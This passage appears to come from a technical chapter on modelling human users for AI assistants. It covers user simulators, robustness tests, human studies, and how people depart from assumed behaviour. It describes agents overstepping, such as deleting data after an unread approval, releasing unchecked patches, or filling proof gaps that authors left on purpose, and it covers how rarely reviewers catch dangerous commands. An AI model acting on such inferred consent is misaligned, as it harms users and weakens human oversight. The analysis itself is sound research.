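| Real people | The assistant works for people like the participants, on tasks like those in the study. | Rare behaviour, other kinds of user and the effects of long use |

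When a late stage of testing reveals a failure, designers should add a test for it at an earlier stage. For example, if a participant confuses the assistant by answering two questions in one message, the designers can write a scripted partner that does the same and use it to test every later version of the assistant.

### Held-out human models

The test clone in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study was a held-out model. Testing with held-out models is quick, but the choice of test partners can favour one training method. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) used 20 held-out partners for Overcooked, half of them clones and half hand-written planners with human-like delays and mistakes. Agents trained with both kinds scored clearly higher than agents trained only with clones, most likely because the test partners were the same mixture.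 The two groups did about equally well on a separate set of robustness tests. A designer should therefore hold back at least one type of partner that none of the competing assistants has trained with.

### Partners that break an assumption

Like a unit test in software, each robustness test in that study checks one specific case. Knott and colleagues put an agent in a situation where the right response is obvious and check whether it responds correctly within a time limit. Some tests change the kitchen, for example by leaving a finished soup on the counter. Others change the partner, who might block the onion supply or insist on carrying a soup through the spot where the agent is standing. In the hardest tests, which require memory, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's work.

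Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a trained network may pass from one square and fail from the next.

No trained agent scored above 65% on the unit tests. The tests were passable, since a hand-written planner scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests. The agents' test results often did not match their average scores in play. When agents began their training games from positions in human recordings, they did better on the unit tests, but their average scores stayed the same or fell. A designer who looked only at the average would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents more robust.

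Trials with people are a poor way to find rare failures. If one user in 500 does something that breaks the assistant, a study with 60 people has an 89% chance of missing it. The designer would need about 1,500 people for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, yet if the assistant had 100,000 users, about 200 of them would do it.

A useful test partner is difficult to work with but still leaves the agent something worthwhile to do. A program that searches for the partner that hurts the agent most may not find one like this. In a cooperative cooking game, for example, the partner it finds could block the serving hatch all game, so that no agent could score.

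For other systems, the assumption register can supply the list of tests. Each contract needs at least one test in which the person does their part and one in which they don't. In the entry about deleting a database column, for example, the developer has 600 seconds to type the column's name. One scripted developer could stay silent, another could type the wrong name, and a third could type the right name after 601 seconds. The column should still exist after all three tests.

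Knott and colleagues left out situations with more than one reasonable response, which were rare in their kitchens. Such situations are common in conversation, so tests of language-model agents usually check the final result instead of whether the agent made a particular move.

### Difficult users in conversation

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off topic, lose patience or send half-finished messages. A separate program tracks which details the customer has given and makes sure the customer gives the rest before the conversation ends, so the agent doesn't fail because the customer left out something it needed.

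GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on a set of booking tasks was 92.7% with cooperative customers, 89.3% with customers who went off topic and 88.2% with those who sent incomplete messages. With customers who did both, it fell to 76.1%, a larger drop than the two separate drops combined. A test suite should therefore include some partners who break two assumptions at once.

The way researchers build the simulator also affects the results. When they only described the two behaviours in the simulator's prompt, GPT-4.1-mini still succeeded 87.6% of the time, so that simulator would have made the agent look much more robust.

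Shim and colleagues also show that testing only with cooperative users can hide failures. A small model they trained on conversations with cooperative users succeeded with 91.6% of such users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult users to the training data raised these success rates to 93.5% and 85.7%.

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 234 tasks, one with an ideal user and six with different kinds of difficult user. Missing details lowered success rates the most. GPT-5.4, the best of 19 models overall, succeeded on 44.0% of tasks with the ideal user, 41.5% when the user wandered off to side goals, and 24.8% when the user left out important details. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations, 22.6% contained some kind of difficult behaviour, most often missing details.

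Distractions were the most harmful behaviour in Shim and colleagues' study but the least harmful for the leading models in Yang and colleagues' later study. One likely reason is that Shim's customers complained when the agent ignored their small talk, while Yang's users couldn't react because their messages were written in advance. Fixed messages also make it hard to give an agent credit for asking a good question. In Yang's study, the missing details could be inferred from context, and the researchers counted stopping to wait for clarification as a failure.

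A simulator that reacts avoids this problem, but the language model playing the user can change which agent ranks first. In Singh, Saeidi and colleagues' *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), simulated users have moods and can quit if the agent wastes their time. GLM-5.3 ranked first among the agents when GLM-5.2 played the user, completing 66.5% of the tasks on all three attempts. When an older Qwen model played the user, GLM-5.3's score dropped to 31.7% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first.

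Singh and colleagues report the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in every attempt, because an average success rate doesn't show how consistent the model is. With GLM-5.2 as the user, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 78.6% of individual attempts. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have passed all three attempts on about 49% of them (0.786³). It actually did so on 66.5%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which a designer can find and examine.

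*AgentWorld* (2026) gives its simulated users different personalities while keeping the task the same, because very agreeable users may hide real problems with an agent.

### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

In τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave that role to 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, following the same instructions a simulator would receive. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on these tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

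They compared people and simulators on four aspects of behaviour:

- Communication style covers features such as message length and politeness.
- Information pattern measures how much the customer says early on and how many details, such as order numbers, they pack into each message.
- Clarification covers questions, expressions of doubt and challenges such as "are you sure?"
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

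Each aspect contains several features that a program can count. For a feature with value M for the simulator and H for people, the similarity score is

Dice = 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) · 100

If people ask a clarifying question in 20% of turns and the simulator does so in 5%, the score is 2 · 5 / (20 + 5) · 100 = 40. A simulator that asked in 80% of turns would also score 40, so the score measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction. Each aspect's score is the average of its features' scores.

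The User-Sim Index combines these four scores, D₁ to D₄, with two others:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)] / 6

ECE measures how much the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap in success rates at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. People and the simulator also rate the agent afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1, and MAE is the average difference between their ratings.

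Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with one another and got an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Its biggest weakness was style, where it scored 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people.

The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. Simulators also gave information early and rarely pushed back. In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode, got an error, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

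This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The rate was lower with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

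More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Only the GPT family clearly improved with general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.

Prompting didn't solve the problem either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. It became less polite, as they intended, but the share of turns in which it expressed doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

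The study also found problems with how benchmarks measure an agent's success. τ-bench checks the final state of a database. Participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants may have been wrong, since they couldn't inspect the database, and in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, people who couldn't see the board accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. But the benchmark also has known errors, and a correct refusal can count as a failure on one measure and a success on the other. A designer needs both measures and should read the conversations where their results differ.

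The human figures also have limits. The participants lived in the United States and were role-playing, with no real money or holiday at stake. The researchers also discarded conversations when GPT-5 judged that the participant had role-played badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had approved. If such a filter mostly rejects odd or impatient customers, the remaining participants will look more cooperative than real customers.

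### Matching the full range of users

Averages can also make a simulator look more realistic than it is. If half of users write 5-word messages and half write 25-word messages, a simulator that always writes 15 words gets a perfect similarity score for length, although no user writes messages of that length.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare the whole range of behaviour instead. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user made requests, gave context, responded and so on. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c, Q(c) is the share of simulated users and M is the average of the two, the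 gap is

JS = ½ Σ P(c) · log[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) · log[Q(c)/M(c)]

The measure is zero when the shares match in every group. It grows when the simulator fails to reproduce behaviour that people show or produces behaviour that they don't.

The gap between two sets of real users with similar coding goals was 0.028. The simulator closest to real users, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a gap of 0.246, and GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.248. Most gaps were larger for writing. Size alone didn't help much here either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter one.

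Mehri and colleagues narrowed the gap by combining simulators with different habits. Suppose half of real users give every detail at once and half give them bit by bit. One simulator gives everything at once 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. Each is a poor match, but an equal mixture has the right proportions. Mixing simulators with the same habits doesn't help, and most of the 24 simulators behaved alike.

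The two studies rank some models very differently. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, came last of the 31 simulators on the User-Sim Index, with 46.9, but its gap on coding conversations was 0.247, almost the smallest. Playing an airline customer requires keeping to a detailed script, and the model may do this badly. A designer should therefore check a simulator against people doing the same task rather than rely on its results on other tasks.

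Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people on planning tasks with 1,856 simulated ones. People tended to work step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An assistant tested only on the simulated users would have to revise its plans less often in response to new wishes.

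Simulators may also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They also made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Those errors can cancel out, so a simulator that predicts the right average may still be wrong about which tasks the agent needs to improve on.

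### Collaborative Gym

Simulated users may reveal the same kinds of failure as real people even if the agent's success rate with them is different. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Collaborative Gym* with three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing data. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can edit it or send a message at any time. The researchers examined 150 sessions with real people and 150 with a simulated user. The table shows how many sessions of each type contained each kind of failure.

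| Failure | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, such as not reporting progress | 65% | 80% |
| Awareness of the situation, such as ignoring earlier messages | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | 39% | 43% |
| Awareness of the tools and their limits | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the individual | 16% | 11% |

Across the more detailed error types, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.803, so the simulator was a good guide to which problems were common. But it showed fewer than half as many failures involving tools as the real sessions. The researchers based their list of errors on the real sessions, so it may leave out failures that occur only with simulated users.

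Here the agent looked worse with the simulated user than with real people, the opposite of the result in τ-bench. With the simulator, 74% of trip-planning sessions produced a finished plan within the step limit. With real people and the same type of agent, all of them did, because the participants made sure the work got done. How a simulator distorts the results depends on what people contribute to the task.

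When people were shown a real session and a simulated one, they correctly identified the simulated one only 56.9% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Yet real and simulated sessions had very different finishing rates, so looking realistic is weak evidence that a simulator will give the right results.

### Designing a study with people

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then giving people a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every area the assistant will cover. The designer should report whether the assistants rank the same with people as with simulators. A designer who uses some of the human conversations to improve the simulator has to hold others back for testing it.

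Participants should be people who would use the assistant, and they should preferably test it on work they need to do anyway. Shao and colleagues recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need. A study of a coding assistant should include developers who are new to the code base as well as those who wrote it, and people who write in a second language if the assistant will have such users. Before the study, the designer should set the rules for excluding participants. The designer should also report the results with everyone included, since an inattentive participant may be a typical user.

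To show that the assistant helps, a study has to compare people working with it to people working alone. Testing the agent alone is also useful. If people score 60 alone, the agent scores 80 alone, and together they score 70, the assistant has helped the person, but the person has made the result worse than the agent's own, perhaps by overruling good suggestions. Shao and colleagues compared the joint work only with the agent's solo work. Participants preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work, but this doesn't show how well they would have done alone. People may also favour work they helped to make, so someone else should rate the results without knowing how they were produced.

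If each participant works both alone and with the assistant, differences in skill between participants don't distort the comparison, but people improve with practice and get tired. The usual solution is to have half of them start alone and half start with the assistant. Let d be the true benefit of the assistant and p the improvement from having already done one task. Those who start alone appear to gain d + p from the assistant, and those who start with it appear to gain d − p. If d is 10 points and p is 6, the two groups show gains of 16 and 4, which average to the true benefit of 10.

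The tasks should also differ between the two rounds, since nobody can solve the same bug twice as if it were new. Each task should appear equally often in both conditions. If people learn something from the assistant that they then use when working alone, this method doesn't work and the designer needs separate groups.

Objective measures should include time, success, and mistakes that the person didn't notice. For a coding assistant, that means checking a week later whether the patch still works. Ratings of effort, trust and control capture what these measures miss. In Shao and colleagues' study, people usually preferred the related-work sections they had written with the agent, but rated the experience only 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis. Many had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to direct the agent step by step.

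Finally, the designer should report results for the worst-served users as well as the average. This can mean giving the average score of the lowest-scoring tenth of participants or comparing groups, such as beginners and experts. Results from small groups can be misleading, though. Suppose the assistant works for 70% of people in every group, and a study has ten groups of five. There is an 83% chance that at least one group will have two successes or fewer, which would look like a serious failure even though it happened by chance. The designer should therefore name the groups beforehand, recruit enough people for each, and retest any group that does badly, using new participants.

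## How people depart from the assumptions in use, and what that does to joint work

Some departures show up only after release, when people use an assistant for months on their own work. The person then usually has to get the problem fixed. In 90.5% of the disputes with coding agents that Tang and colleagues collected, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. In 91.5% of the 1,504 cases with a resolution in the logs, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. It corrected itself in only 3%, though the study would have missed mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, as well as those that nobody noticed.

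### Seven kinds of departure

A departure is behaviour that a system's stated assumptions rule out or treat as very unlikely. The table groups departures by cause. For each cause, it gives an example that starts with what a developer does and ends with how they react to the agent's mistake.

| Cause and example | Agent's wrong inference and next action | Developer's reaction | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
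| Slip: they click "keep the old format" by accident. | It infers a preference and converts other files back. | They undo the changes. | One odd choice, often soon reversed |
| Steady bias: they tend to pick the first library on a list. | It infers that they like that library and keeps listing it first. | They keep picking it. | Choices change when the order changes |
| Inattention: they approve a deletion without reading the message. | It infers consent and deletes the data. | They find the loss later and trust the agent less. | The same quick answer to every request |
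| Misuse of advice: they treat the agent's estimate as a second opinion, though it rests on their own data. | It takes their agreement as confirmation and commits to the schedule. | They promise a date and miss it. | Confidence rises after advice that contains nothing new |
| Unseen choice: they leave a function unfinished because the design may change. | It infers that they haven't got round to it and finishes it. | They delete or rewrite the code. | They keep working around the gap |
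| Changed goal: they ask for a PDF, then for a web page. | It treats both requests as current and builds a web page with PDF page breaks. | They repeat the request. | New instructions conflict with old ones |
| Adaptation: they stop testing patches because the agent's patches usually work. | It takes their silence to mean that the patch passed their tests, and releases it. | They start testing again after customers complain. | Habits drift over weeks of use |

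A single action is rarely enough to show why a person took it. If a developer approves a deletion and later regrets it, they may have clicked the wrong button, skipped the message or changed their plans since. An agent that has seen only the approval can't tell which of these happened.

### Slips and steady biases

A slip does the most damage when the system assumes that the person is very reliable, as in the earlier example where one choice overturned a belief of 90%. An undo button limits the damage, but only if the system interprets the undo correctly. If it counts the slip and the reversal as one choice each way, they cancel out. Someone who undoes a choice has probably shown quite clearly what they want, so the system should discard the slip and keep the reversal.

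Steady biases are harder to handle because repetition makes them look like preferences. Suppose a developer likes two libraries equally but picks whichever is listed first 70% of the time, and the agent always lists library A first. The agent assumes that the developer prefers one library by one unit and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

After 20 choices, A will typically lead 14 to 6. With β = 1, that lead of eight gives odds of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of a preference that doesn't exist.

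More choices from the same list would only make the agent more confident. If the agent shuffled the list each time, A would come first about half the time and the picks would even out. The agent could also measure the bias by comparing the developer's choices under the two orders.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

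The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

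Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different testers and don't show how individuals changed over time.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. But many users do seem to find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 62% had turned them off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

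A designer who overestimates the reviewer will badly underestimate the risk. The share of all commands that are dangerous and still get through is

P(dangerous) × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the design assumes that reviewers catch 90% of those. The designer then expects 100 dangerous commands to pass in every million commands. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, 864 would pass, which is 8.6 times as many as expected. At the 5% rate after 50 prompts, 950 would pass, or 9.5 times as many. These ratios are the same however common dangerous commands are.

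Inattention also makes an approval weaker evidence that a command is safe. Suppose people approve 97% of safe commands. If they also approve 10% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.10, or 9.7. If they approve 86.4% of dangerous ones, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. In the second case, an agent that treats approvals as informed consent and uses them to decide what it may do next time is relying on almost no evidence.

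### Checking without finding the fault

People can also check the work and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

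Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. Most of the misses happened despite some effort, since participants did some checking of their own in 65 cases. In 23 of those 65, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

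Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. They then failed to fix four of the faults they had recognised.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the fault. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the fault. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, and they spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing. If an agent assumes that a confident user who is busy typing is being careful, the opposite may therefore be true.

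After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success with hidden faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but they targeted their checks and interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the gain.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one that visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 faults. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

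### When advice makes a person worse

An assistant can also lower the quality of someone's decisions by giving them accurate advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the effect of advice into two parts:

loss without advice − loss with advice = value of the new information − penalty for misuse

The value of the new information is how much the advice would reduce the person's expected loss if they used it perfectly. The penalty is how far their actual decisions are, on average, from those a perfect reasoner would make with the same information. The equation holds exactly for several common measures of error, including squared error. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

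One form of misuse is *correlation neglect*, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they come partly from the same source. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If they draw on different evidence, flags from both raise it to 83%.

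But suppose the AI system only repeats the doctor's reading of the same X-ray. Its flag then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes it for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83% and may start treatment, although about 14 in every 15 such patients are healthy.

Suppose a developer estimates from past projects that a database migration will take 10 days, and from a trial run that it will take 20. If the two sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is 15 days. An assistant then reads the log of the same trial run and also says 20. The estimate should stay at 15 because the assistant has added no new evidence, but a developer who counts the trial run twice will average the three numbers and get 16.7.

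If either source alone would give an average squared error of 1, the developer's own estimate has an average squared error of 1/2. The advice adds no new information, so its value is 0, and the penalty of 1/18 raises the error to 5/9, about 11% more than without the assistant.

Amin and colleagues derive the general result for someone who makes this mistake. Let τ₀ be the reliability of what the person believed beforehand, τ_H that of their own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's evidence, each measured as one over the variance of its errors. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared error is

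1/T + 2λ·τ_A / T²

The first term is what the error would be if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. In the migration example, all three reliabilities and λ are 1, so the error is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9.

If λ is below one half, advice always helps, even when the person ignores the overlap. If λ is above one half, advice helps only if it is strong enough, and otherwise hurts. For example, if λ is 0.6 and both τ₀ and τ_H are 1, the person does better without the AI when τ_A is below 0.4. When τ_A is between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Above that, the AI alone does better than the person with advice, because the person still gives extra weight to evidence that the AI's answer already includes.

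Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better as AI improves, but their conclusion assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would always add something if they knew anything the AI didn't. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable each source is, so it leaves out those who trust an assistant too much or ignore it.

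An assistant can make the same mistake about the person. If the developer now says "about 17 days" and the assistant treats this as independent support for its own estimate, it counts the trial run yet again. One remedy is for the assistant to state its sources, for example "I used the same trial run as you". Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

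### Gaps that people left on purpose

People often have a reason for leaving something undone, and that reason may not be recorded. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) studies this in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. An author can postpone part of a proof by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the rest for now.

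The researchers restored nine projects written by people to their state just before each human change. They asked three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, to "take the next step", and compared the agents' changes with the human ones.

Between 59% and 92% of the existing definitions that the agents edited contained a "sorry", depending on the agent, compared with 19% for people. People more often worked on the surrounding argument, making small changes to several connected definitions. Their median edit to an existing definition was 20 characters, while the agents' medians ranged from 84 to 150. People were also at least eight times as likely to delete a definition.

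An author may postpone a proof because it is dull, because it depends on a result that nobody has formalised yet, or because they expect to change the statement. Of the gaps that agents chose to edit, between 25% and 48% later received a new statement. A proof of the old statement could then be useless, and the author would still have to read it before discarding it.

The agents read the request reasonably, since it named no particular task and a Lean project isn't complete until every "sorry" is gone. Many of the gaps they chose also kept their original statements, so some of this work could have saved the authors time. The agents' changes never reached the authors, so the study can't show how people would have reacted. The projects were public and older than the models, so the later versions may have been in the models' training data. Gyevnár and DeDeo point out that this would make the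 agents look more like the authors than they are.

A better human model could help an agent notice that someone has worked around a gap in a proof for weeks. But that person may behave the same way whether they are waiting for a better statement or find the proof tedious. They know the reason and could record it in a few words, such as "statement may change" or "please fill in". An agent could then leave the first kind of gap alone and work on the second.

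### Requests that change midway

The assistance game in the first section keeps a person's values fixed, but people revise their requests as they see results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 500,000 times users interrupted Claude Code. About 5% were to change the requirements, while 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. The 5% doesn't include changes users request after the agent has finished.

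Language models often handle these changes badly. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. The final request was always the same as in the original task. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, 29% to 45% after a conversation with a few changes, and 18% to 26% after one with many.

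In a comparison that gave partial credit, the average score was 0.778 with a single message and 0.469 after a changing conversation. It was 0.734 when the user stated the full request at the start and then only confirmed it over the same number of turns, so length alone didn't cause the drop. The hardest conversations averaged about 37 turns in an initial trial and contained many reversals, so most real users will cause less trouble.

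Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* that a model may go wrong after a user proposes a change and then rejects it, even though the task is unchanged. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports large drops in leading models' performance when users reveal, revise or switch their requests over several turns.

Summarising the conversation isn't enough, because a summary can keep both the old requirement and its replacement. Zhang and colleagues tried two tools that compress the history, and neither clearly helped. Using a separate model to maintain a list of the requirements still in force raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations of medium difficulty. With a perfect list it reached 0.549, still well below the single-message score. The old conversation stayed in the agent's context, so the agent could use something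 out of date even with a correct list of what the user wanted. For an important task, it may be safer to confirm the final list with the user and then start afresh with only that list.

A system that keeps an explicit belief can allow for change directly. Before each update, it mixes its current belief with its starting belief b₀:

b′(θ) = (1 − ρ) · b(θ) + ρ · b₀(θ)

where ρ is the chance that the person's goal has changed since their last action. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a developer wants a PDF rather than a web page, and then receives two messages that are each four times as likely from someone who wants a web page. With a fixed goal, it still puts 54% on the PDF. With ρ at 0.2 and an even starting belief, it puts only 26% on the PDF. The disadvantage is that the agent also becomes less sure about people who haven't changed their minds.

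### How people change with use

People's habits change as they learn what a system can do. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an agent that runs longer without approval also gives its user more chances to interrupt. People who dislike the tool may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may differ from the new group in more than experience. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often used agents were no better at catching hidden faults than those who seldom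 did, but better programmers tended to catch more.

Mistakes can teach people when to rely on a system. In interviews for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), some engineers said that trusting an assistant too much early on had made them more careful. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people and language models in a game where partners must coordinate the timing of their moves. Only the people became steadily more successful during the game with all five types of partner. Designers can therefore expect users to compensate for some of a system's quirks, as the Overcooked players did when they learned to keep clear of an agent that always took the same route.

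People learn less when they never find out whether the AI's advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. An earlier analysis had found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along.

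In studies where the AI explained its advice, people and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone when participants got no such feedback, and 0.30 above it when they did. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. The result still fits a simple account in which convincing explanations make people trust the AI more, and people learn from feedback when not to trust it.

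People may also behave differently because their partner is an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) used a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. With human partners, the most common strategy, used by 40% of people, was to copy the partner's last move. With an AI partner and the same chance to exchange messages, the study found nobody using that strategy, and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% when the partner was human. A model of human behaviour based on games between people would have predicted retaliation that did not occur.

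Some of the ways people adapt to an AI make the team weaker. Moghaddam and Alipour describe evidence that repeated AI advice can erode the knowledge that only the person had. If people are left mainly with knowledge the AI also has, they are less able to correct it, and its agreement with them is weaker evidence that they are right. Gyevnár and DeDeo worry about a related effect in mathematics. Their agents tended to avoid unusual statements and the densely connected middle of a proof, so mathematicians who want more help may start writing shorter and more predictable proofs. This is a forecast, since their study didn't follow anyone over time.

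Studies rarely last long enough to observe such changes. In 23 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, neither the people nor the system adapted, and only seven looked at the two adapting to each other.

### Redesigning the person's role or improving the model

To choose a remedy, a designer can ask whether the problem would disappear if the system predicted the person perfectly. A system that accounted for a developer's habit of picking the first option, or identified which of their requests was current, could serve them better without the developer having to change. In these cases it makes sense to improve its model of the person.

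Inattention is different because predicting it doesn't prevent the harm. Even if a perfect model predicted that the reviewer would approve the dangerous command, the command would still run. The designer has to stop relying on that approval and give the person a task they can do well. Asking less often would help only a little, because even early in their sessions the testers stopped just 17% of the planted commands. At that rate, 8.3 times as many dangerous commands would get through as if reviewers stopped the assumed 90%.

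A more promising change is to have people review plans instead of individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Reviewing a plan fits the part of the work they already direct. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with them, though people may also reject plans more often than commands because plans are more often wrong. A sound plan can include a dangerous command, so the few commands that can't be undone still need a separate safeguard, such as having the person type the name of the database column in the earlier register.

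The new role also has to suit what the person knows. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices at the task still reached a confirmed success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. A novice may need the agent to suggest a specific test, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, and explain what each result would mean. People also differ in how closely they want to watch the agent. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), some users of a coding agent cared mainly about the outcome, while others inspected its steps often. One valued being able to ask what the agent was doing without stopping it.

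When people misuse an assistant's advice, the assistant usually needs a model of what they already know, so it can point out what is new, and they need regular feedback, so they can learn how far to trust it. When people leave gaps on purpose, the assistant needs a model that treats inaction as a possible choice, and people need an easy way to give their reasons.

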